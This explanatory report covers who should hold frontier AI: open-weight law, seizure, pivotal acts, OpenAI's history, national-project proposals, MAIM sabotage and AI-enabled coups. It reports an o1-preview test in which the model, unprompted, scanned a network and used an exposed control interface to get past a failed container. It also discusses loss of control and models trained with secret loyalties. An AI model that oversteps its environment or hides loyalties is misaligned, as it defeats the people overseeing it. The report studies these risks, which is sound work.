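### May a developer publish frontier weights now?

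A US developer probably breaks no federal law by publishing its own weights while no order is in force. Congress had passed no statute specifically on open weights by early December 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech. However, an engineer who published the weights without the company's permission could face prosecution for stealing trade secrets.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. These duties apply to both open and closed releases, but the act does not let the state forbid a release.

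Federal policy in 2026 mostly favored open weights. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review of frontier models reportedly leaves out American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Some officials had suggested export controls on Chinese open models after accusations that Chinese companies had trained them on the outputs of American ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over those accusations. Companies campaigned against restrictions, and an industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights spread the gains from AI and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

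Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but objects to exempting open models from review because they also carry foreseeable risks. This is a good objection, because a review is most useful before a release that can't be undone.

The only relevant bill to pass either house of Congress is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. It deals with access to models rather than their publication, and would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet.

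### Publishing when an order is expected

A developer that expects a government order is not bound by it until the government issues it, but several kinds of law could still make publication unlawful or very costly.

Export law is the government's quickest tool. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It apparently used one in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights a better fit for export law than access to a hosted model, because the weights are the technology itself.

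If a developer published weights after receiving such a letter, it and the government would disagree about whether the exclusion for published material applied. The developer would say that the weights left export control as soon as they were public. It could add that the old encryption rules expressly defined posting software online as an export, so the government knew how to restrict publication when it wanted to. Officials would answer that the weights were still controlled when the developer uploaded them, and that the exclusion cannot excuse the act the letter forbade. A court could accept either argument, and a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

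In *Jones v. SEC* (1936), the Supreme Court stated that a defendant who knows of a suit for an injunction "acts at his peril" even before the judge rules, because a court can later make him undo what he has done. Nobody can undo the publication of model weights, so a judge would have to use damages or other penalties instead. Once an injunction is in force, anyone who knowingly breaches it risks punishment for contempt.

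US officials can normally classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, which excludes weights that a company trained for itself. A version built under a classified contract could be classified. Officials could also argue that the weights of a model that can design nuclear weapons contain restricted data and are therefore "born secret", though this would be a new use of the Atomic Energy Act. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress private inventions, but only those in patent applications, and developers generally keep their weights as trade secrets.

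Obstruction law is harder to apply, because its best-known offences involve destroying or hiding evidence, and a developer that publishes its weights does neither. A federal statute on property that the government is entitled to seize fits better. It makes it a crime to transfer such property, or take "any action" with it, to prevent or impair a lawful seizure, even before the seizure begins. A prosecutor would argue that publication denied the government the exclusive control it wanted. The developer would reply that officials could still take every copy it held. The result would depend on why the developer published and on whether the planned seizure was lawful, which the steel case shows cannot be assumed.

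Company law limits directors' freedom to publish model weights even if the government does nothing. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors make in good faith, on good information and without a personal stake. A board can publish weights as a business strategy, as Meta and Moonshot AI have done. But a board that gave away the company's most valuable asset to defeat a government seizure would have trouble showing what the company gained. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge held that the directors of an ordinary company cannot pursue a social mission at the expense of its shareholders' financial interests.

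The shareholders might also lose the compensation that the government would owe them for a seizure, because publication would destroy the trade secret and most of its market value. Investors could reasonably ask why the board gave up a claim that might be worth many billions of dollars.

Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. Their boards could therefore defend a costly release more easily than an ordinary company's board could, if they honestly believed it served the public. They would still have to consider the harm an irreversible release could do. Neither kind of company may knowingly break the law, so this extra freedom would be of little use once the company received a valid order.

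## Early views on who should hold a superintelligence, 2001 to 2023

A handful of philosophers and programmers argued about who should hold a superintelligence long before any company had a model worth seizing. They had no such system to examine, so their conclusions depended on guesses about how hard alignment would be and how far ahead of its rivals the first successful project would get.

### Bostrom's singleton

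In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described the singleton, an idea he had first published in 2002. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can defeat any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. People inside a singleton could still pursue their own goals and elect their leaders.

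Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, thought one great advantage of a singleton was that it could solve problems that independent powers might be unable to, such as arms races. But a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. When a single state wrecks its economy, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can copy its neighbours. None of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance might make its rule permanent.

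Bostrom thought a leading AI project might become a singleton because a group with a decisive lead could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up. He did not say how long that lead would need to be. He thought some kind of singleton was more likely than not in the long run, mainly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international organisations. That trend is weak evidence about AI, and he noted that wider use of cryptography might make centrally controlled singletons harder to form.

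He also anticipates the case for settling control in advance. He argues that if one state or small group gets superintelligence first, it might harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. A singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on alignment, argued that the first group to build a superintelligence would have to use it for a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is strict so that researchers can't claim that any useful project qualifies. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count, because somebody could still build a hostile superintelligence the next day.

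Arbital's candidates include an AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, and one that copies fifty researchers' minds into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster. Each copy would get about 27 years of thinking time a day. This would give the researchers time to work on alignment without a race, though it would not solve the problem by itself.

Most later debate has been about the first kind of act, which stops everyone else. Yudkowsky set out the argument for it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

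1. **The first serious failure is fatal.** Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI kills everyone, so nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.
2. **Other groups will soon catch up.** AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Yudkowsky guessed that five more groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. An agreement among the biggest developers to hold back would only buy time, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.
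3. **A weak, safe system does not help.** A careful group that restricts its AI to harmless tasks leaves a careless one free to build something dangerous six months later.
4. **The first careful group therefore has to stop the others.** It must do so while few groups have AGI. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. He did not actually recommend this, and used it to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be.
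5. **An AI that can do this is itself dangerous.** Its builders would be running a system capable of killing everyone, and would depend on having designed it not to.

To burn the world's GPUs, a developer would have to keep its lead, be willing to interfere by force with other people's property around the world, and get its AI to perform an enormous task safely without the chance to learn from repeated failures. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could do the job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that no developer was on course to manage even that, so *AGI Ruin* mostly explains why he expected failure and does not give companies a plan to follow.

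The second step is the most open to doubt. Yudkowsky offered no data for the figures of two years and five groups. Governments could also restrict access to advanced chips, which might lengthen the leader's head start or help bring about the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky allowed for. In either case, governments could do some of the stopping, and it would no longer follow that an AI developer has to do it.

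### Critch's objection

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with safe AGI should shut down all the others by force, such as by wiping their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, or threatening to do such things. Critch disagreed. He accepted that some project would probably build an unsafe AGI if the world allowed it, but argued that a laboratory would not have to stop the others by itself. Well before it had AGI, it would probably have other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible. Those outsiders could then help to regulate the technology.

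Critch also worried that years of planning for such an act would harm a company. It would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop cooperating with it. Colleagues would distrust anyone who disagreed. Once the company had a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the company down or defend themselves. Employees who left would spread word of the plan, and people at other companies might then fear for their physical safety, race harder and take more risks.

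A company would have good reason to keep such a plan secret, and anyone who discovered it would have good reason to strike first. The plan would also strengthen the government's case for a seizure, because a president who argued that model weights are a weapon could point to the company's own intentions.

Critch thought humanity should develop emergency ways of disabling hardware without explosives, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AI escaped onto the internet. But he objected to AI developers planning such measures.

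Several readers who replied to *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* accepted these costs but doubted the alternative. One pointed out that people who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they don't expect to persuade governments or the United Nations, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another said that a group with less political support needs more technical power, and vice versa. A third questioned a premise that Critch had conceded, and suggested that a safe leading AI could protect people through vaccines, deterrence and negotiated agreements while other projects carried on. That reader later admitted that a leader slowed by its own caution might be overtaken.

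Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposed that many people and institutions bring about the change in many smaller steps. He wrote that this would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. One commenter wondered whether any workable strategy must include steps that are politically unacceptable today.

Critch's expectation that outsiders would respond to evidence has proved fairly accurate. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly after Amazon's warning. But that order covered only one company's models, while a pivotal act is supposed to stop every dangerous project. The term "pivotal act" is now used well beyond this debate, including in a later proposal to release a superintelligence before the state can take it.

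### OpenAI's case for wide distribution

OpenAI's founders feared a single holder more than many holders. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. He added that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes more of the email, in which Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, no government would own it.

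OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). It wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills". Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that one school of thought favoured many AIs and another a small number, and that "probably many is good".

OpenAI's founders made wide distribution of AI conditional on safety. OpenAI's website now gives the aim as AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the announcement originally ended that phrase with "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the original wording, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quotes it. In a November 2015 email, Altman described a stronger safeguard. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology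 that might compromise the safety of humanity. A few directors would therefore have decided whether to release the most dangerous systems.

Critics attacked the idea at once. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, a repost of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares it to mailing every household instructions for a cheap atomic bomb so that no country can monopolise the weapon. In his story, both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. The comparison is unfair to ordinary AI, which has many uses besides destruction, but it shows that the founders' case for protecting people by giving everyone AI assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers.

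### The 2017 emails

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, more than they expected a nonprofit to raise. In July, less than two years after the launch, co-founder Greg Brockman emailed Musk a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks for the date.

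They then fell out over who would control the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he said this would change quickly. The board would grow to perhaps 16 people, of whom he would appoint four. But his terms required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member, so his four appointees could have blocked the expansion that was meant to dilute his power.

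Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, turned Musk down on 20 September, telling him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might create one. In a 2016 email, he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*). Brockman and Sutskever argued that it made no sense to answer this threat with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

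Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI. The two men did not think this was enough, because he might change his mind as the company got closer to building it. They also rejected his view that their ability to resign was a check on him, since a company on the verge of AGI would matter more than any individual in it. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked him how AGI connected to his "political goals". Musk ended the talks within minutes.

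OpenAI (2024) published these emails, with some passages blacked out, while Musk was suing it, so the selection favours its side. The emails still show that OpenAI's founders did not trust one another with sole control. The founders' argument applies equally to a general or a president who promises to give up control later.

OpenAI's stated aim was also changing. An early mission page, from when the company had 60 full-time staff, committed it to spreading AGI's *benefits* as widely and evenly as possible. A company can share benefits, such as cheap access or money, while keeping the model weights private. Altman (2026) still presents the choice as one between power held by a few companies and decentralised power, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he means wide access for users, which is compatible with OpenAI remaining a central provider.

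### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom examined the case for openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), a paper he first circulated in 2016. He looked mainly at the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and research ideas, and asked how this would affect whether an AI does what its designers intend and whether the people it empowers use it for the common good.

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. More of them will then be close to the leader when somebody is about to build a superintelligence, and the leader will have less time to spare. Suppose the final safety work takes six months and can start only once the rest of the system is finished. A leader with a year's head start can do the work and still be first, but one that is three months ahead has to skip it or lose the lead. A leader with a small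 head start could also lose it by adding safeguards that make its AI slower or less capable.

More rivals also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If, for illustration, each of *n* rivals independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27 per cent for three rivals and 88 per cent for twenty. The risk rises with the number of rivals for any individual chance between 0 and 100 per cent.

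Openness also has advantages for safety. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on it, so outside researchers might be especially useful in finding safety problems. He doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, since competition among humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same published code might also share a flaw and all fail together.

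Musk argued that if everyone had AI, no small group could have "AI superpower". Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, but he argued that who gains instead depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, influence goes to those who are already rich or powerful, including governments. If computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, publishing everything else could let a small group supply that idea and take control. Openness also makes a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, less likely. Bostrom thought this could be catastrophic, because if attack turns out to be much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers may have no way to prevent disaster.

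Bostrom also considered how openness affects the chance of nationalisation. Openness about a system's capabilities makes a government takeover easier, because officials can see when and where to step in. Publishing the science and code makes it harder, because development spreads across many groups and countries, leaving less for any one government to seize. A developer that wants to avoid seizure therefore has a motive to publish its methods and conceal its progress. Bostrom thought nearly the opposite would serve the public better. He favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and plans, and had most doubts about openness on code.

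A project could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing early, when it gives up little by doing so, and closing later. But then, as Bostrom noted, its early openness isn't a credible promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI's safety qualification had the same weakness, because OpenAI could use its freedom to withhold dangerous systems to keep valuable ones for itself.

Bostrom thought that, on balance, openness about science and code would probably increase the risk of catastrophe if it continued to the final stages of AI development, though he called his conclusions tentative. Publishing the weights of a frontier model goes further than the openness he mostly discussed, because it gives rivals the trained model as well as the method.

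### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI tried to address the race to build AGI. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also pledged to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

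The clause is a sensible answer to the problem of a leader that cannot pause without risking its lead. If the closest follower stops competing and helps the leader, the leader's head start grows, and it can use some of that time to work on safety. This doesn't require a government to seize anything or anyone to attack a rival.

OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that is close to success would be hard to enforce. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and has a better-than-even chance of success, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The clause does not bind other developers. It also does nothing about a reckless project in the lead, the case that worried Yudkowsky most, and two careful, equally advanced projects might each wait for the other to stop. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* reports that the commitment survived OpenAI's later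 restructuring. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat it, and says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further.

### Assumptions about alignment and the lead

| View | Alignment | The first project's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton, 2005 | Left open, since a singleton could be good or bad | Long enough to stop others from catching up |
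| OpenAI's founding, 2015 | People can direct the AIs they are given | Small, if developers share their research |
| Bostrom on openness, 2017 | May need work that has to wait until the end | Should be longer than that work takes |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Some rivals can be trusted to get it right | Visible up to two years before success |
| Pivotal act, 2022 | Very hard, and most groups will fail | Months, or perhaps two years |
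| Critch, 2022 | Uncertain, so even the leader's AI might deceive it | Less important if outsiders act early |

The founders' case for distribution is strongest if alignment is easy, because the main danger is then the person giving the orders. If alignment is hard, each additional developer adds to the risk of disaster, and the arguments for a single careful project or a worldwide halt become much stronger.

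A long lead is harder to judge, because it helps with safety but also makes abuse of power easier. A developer two years ahead could do Bostrom's six months of safety work and have eighteen months left. If a decisive lead works as he described in 2005, the developer could use those months to make sure that nobody ever caught up.

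## Proposals for a government-led project, 2024 and 2025

Before 2024, most debate about superintelligence concerned what its developer should do with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the developer would not get to decide. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Over the next year, other writers considered what such a project would need and whether it was a good idea.

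### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to react slowly to AI and then move very fast, as it did with Covid. In early March 2020 some officials were still playing down the virus. Within weeks, Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The Manhattan Project also started slowly, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. With AI, the shock that prompts action might be a model that helps amateurs build biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had got into the leading laboratories.

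Aschenbrenner thought literal nationalisation was possible but not necessary. The laboratories might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the senior officials, because the Manhattan Project had been kept secret from Congress. After the most dangerous period, companies could sell civilian products based on the work, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

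Aschenbrenner's main reason was security. If stealing the weights became the top priority of China's intelligence services, he argued, a private company probably could not stop them. Protecting the weights would mean vetting and monitoring researchers, having them work in secure rooms and defending the data centres against physical attack, and much of this requires the state.

He also thought that no chief executive should command what would be, at least at first, the world's most powerful weapon. Americans rely on elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check, rather than letting several companies own arsenals. AI laboratories' own governance structures, he wrote, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The government's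 checks certainly have a longer record, but officers can restrain the government by refusing orders only while it needs them to carry those orders out.

Aschenbrenner argued that a single project would be safer because it could slow down when necessary. Suppose alignment tests give ambiguous results and the researchers want to delay the next training run by three months. A company with a rival close behind may carry on regardless, and a regulator may take longer than three months to decide. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would handle such decisions well, but he thought start-ups would handle them worse.

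He argued against publishing everything, saying that China would get American superintelligence for free and could then build more computers to run it, and that terrorists would get it too. He still saw a role for published models a couple of years behind the best. His argument assumes that the publisher is American. The US government could stop an American company from publishing, but not a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI.

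Aschenbrenner (2024) disclosed in a biographical note that he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gives him a financial reason to want investors to believe AGI is close, but no obvious reason to want the government to take over. His forecast has until 2028 to come true. By early December 2026, the leading laboratories were still separate companies, and the government had used other tools to control them, such as the restrictions on Fable 5.

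### What it would take to secure a project

Aschenbrenner said little about how anyone would protect such a project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, studied this question in *America’s Superintelligence Project* (2025). They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and staff at the leading laboratories.

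In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with some of the former soldiers. One of them described an attack costing less than $20,000 that would destroy a key component. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The centre had cost about $2 billion. Simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack, but nobody had installed them.

Other weaknesses would take years to fix. Data centres depend on Chinese-made electrical parts, which China could tamper with or deliver late. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor servers even when the servers are switched off, so anyone who compromised those chips could reach much of the industry. Several teams had looked into upgrading existing data centres to withstand a hostile state and had tentatively concluded that it could not be done. Harris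 and Harris therefore recommended new sites far from cities, with security designed in from the start.

Insiders are at least as hard to guard against. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of researchers at the leading laboratories were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. According to intelligence officers they interviewed, the Chinese state puts pressure on such people through relatives in China, for instance by withholding medical care. A project that excluded them would lose some of its best staff, so the Harrises proposed faster and more thorough vetting. Carelessness is also a risk. A former OpenAI researcher described one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's best model and another that would have let any employee copy them unnoticed. He said the company knew about both flaws but left them unfixed for months.

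The Harrises concluded that the United States has no real lead over China until it secures its laboratories. American intelligence agencies may not spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies can, so China might learn of a breakthrough before the US government does. This is a good argument for better security but a weaker one for a government takeover, because the government could impose the same security rules on private laboratories. Government ownership also did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. Readers have to take much of the evidence on trust, because most of the sources are anonymous and the Harrises blacked out many passages.

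### Loss of control and who would run it

A secure project could still build an AI system it could not control. Harris and Harris cite a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a software container, a sealed-off environment for running programs. The container failed to start because of a mistake by the testers. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new container that printed the text.

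The Harrises also asked 12 current or former researchers at the laboratories how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligence. Few of the alignment researchers they spoke to put the chance below 10 per cent, and typical answers ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. These private conversations can't establish the true probability, but they show that some people close to the work were worried. The Harrises wanted an official with technical expertise and some authority over the whole project, protection for whistleblowers, and the power to halt development if control looked too difficult.

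The proposals also called for the United States to delay China's progress with offensive operations while building its own system as quickly as security allowed. These aims conflict, because officials who had sabotaged Chinese laboratories to protect a lead would find it hard to give up that lead because of an ambiguous safety test.

Most of the specialists the Harrises asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. The Harrises suggested that the Department of Energy, which already oversees nuclear laboratories and supercomputers, should supervise it while AI companies did the work.

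At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of GDP, which today would be about $100 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to a single programme, OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Analysts expected the big cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal spending that Congress sets each year. The Harrises therefore proposed letting private investors earn returns on any products that were safe to sell, while the government paid for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

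### Control without ownership

In August 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that soft nationalisation, in which the government tightens its control step by step, was more likely than a new Manhattan Project.

They thought full nationalisation would be too expensive and disruptive. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Taking Nvidia, which made most of the world's AI chips, would have cost about $3 trillion. American officials also tend to believe that private competition explains the country's lead in technology. And the government doesn't need to own a laboratory to keep its models from China or use them for cyber defence.

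Cheng and Katzke listed 13 kinds of lever, each of which the government could apply lightly or heavily:

| Area | Levers |
|---|---|
| Management | Overseeing daily operations; directing them; joint projects with government |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, uses of a model and computing power |
| Security | Rules on staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity and the containment of models |
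| Finance | Government shareholdings; special taxes or limits on profits |

A government that used most of these levers forcefully would control nearly everything an owner controls. One reader objected that the legal and financial obstacles to nationalisation would matter only while officials were mildly worried. If officials came to believe that superintelligence was about to arrive and might be uncontrollable, they would find a way to nationalise the laboratories or do something very similar. The authors partly agreed, but replied that officials would probably take several years to become that worried and would try milder measures first, and that the results of those measures would help determine whether the government fully nationalised the laboratories.

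Events up to December 2026 fit soft nationalisation better than a single project. But they don't resolve the reader's objection, because no government has yet faced a system it believed to be a superintelligence.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, imagines what a very worried government might do. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to the leading company, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The leading company uses part of its advantage to slow down and make its AI safer. The authors did not recommend this. They said the ending made optimistic assumptions about alignment and showed how people might muddle through with a lot of luck.

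A president might have the legal power to do something similar. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that the act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. If the president sent all the most advanced chips to one project, nobody else could train a frontier model, though every company would keep its owners. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. It would at least be easier to defend than seizing the data centres, because the act's seizure powers lapsed in 1953.

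### Why a national project might provoke sabotage

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises wanted a project that would keep the United States ahead of China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would not let such a project finish. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

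They were especially worried about the point when AI systems take over AI research. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does excellent research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the developer would make a decade's progress in a year, and a rival a few months behind might never catch up.

If the Americans lost control of their system, it could kill people in China as well as in the United States, and if they kept control, they could use it to dominate China. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so its leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project early. American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

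A rival could begin with spying and then escalate:

1. **Covert sabotage:** bribed insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often.
2. **Open cyberattacks:** hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
3. **Physical attacks:** missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre or its power supply.
4. **Wider conflict:** the rival attacks many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

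Defending against all these threats would be very difficult. Burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building one above ground, and could raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Burial would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. A rival could also attack during construction, since satellites would easily spot the site.

Hendrycks and colleagues advised governments not to race for sole control of a superintelligence, because they considered such a race unsafe. They proposed that rival powers tell each other which actions would trigger which response, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. Under this strategy, a government could still supervise its laboratories, protect their model weights and buy AI for its army.

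The Harrises replied that sabotage would be just as likely if AI were left to private companies. They have a point, because a private American superintelligence would frighten China for the same reasons as a public one. The logic of MAIM therefore counts against any rush to build superintelligence, whoever owns the laboratory. A declared national project might still provoke an earlier attack, since it would leave less doubt about what the United States intended.

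MAIM may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a government would have to judge from intercepted messages and power use whether a rival's training run was dangerous. It might notice a sudden speed-up in automated research too late, or attack an ordinary project because its spies were too nervous. The Harrises note that a developer can easily keep a safe copy of a model's weights, so wrecking a data centre would mainly delay the project.

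### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner called a government project inevitable. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, disagreed in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper argues that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one, because two developers can each cover their costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. It adds that the government can get what it needs through contracts with several companies. The paper also asks whether merging them would be desirable.

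Merging Western AI companies into one government-led project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit depends on what would have happened without the merger. Regulators might have slowed the companies down anyway, and companies sometimes compete to look safer, for example by publishing safety research or exposing flaws in each other's models.

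A government-led project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, and pooling its chips would add another six. If China responds by merging its own laboratories and gains six months, the American lead is back to 12. If bureaucracy then slows the American project by three months, the lead falls to nine. A government that had set up the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause when that was most needed.

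A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the state with security, but it would also be a more attractive target, and spies would probably go after it sooner. Forethought believed that merging projects was more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and small states, which would struggle to get past the stronger defences, than from China, which has the skill to do so and would have more reason to try.

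Concentration of power was Forethought's deciding argument against a merger. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be. Lawmakers could require it to sell access and submit to outside checks, but Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules later.

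Forethought concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stressed its uncertainty. It considered how well projects were run more important than how many there were. For instance, a government could keep the leading company from pulling too far ahead by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

Much of the argument over a single project depends on how likely a misaligned AI is to take over. Forethought's authors put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent. Somebody who put it at 50 per cent could reasonably prefer a single project, even if it raised the risk of dictatorship. One critic objected, much as Bostrom had about openness, that every extra project adds another chance of disaster. Another thought a merger would greatly slow progress. That would be a drawback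 in a race with China, but an advantage if alignment researchers need more time.

### AI-enabled coups

Constitutional checks on a government project depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the state, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, but advanced AI could do both jobs.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways this could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy:

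- **Replacing people.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside a laboratory could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If the army then used the model, or the laboratory used it to build later ones, the loyalty could spread.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives could keep the best systems for hacking, persuasion and planning to themselves until they were strong enough to act.

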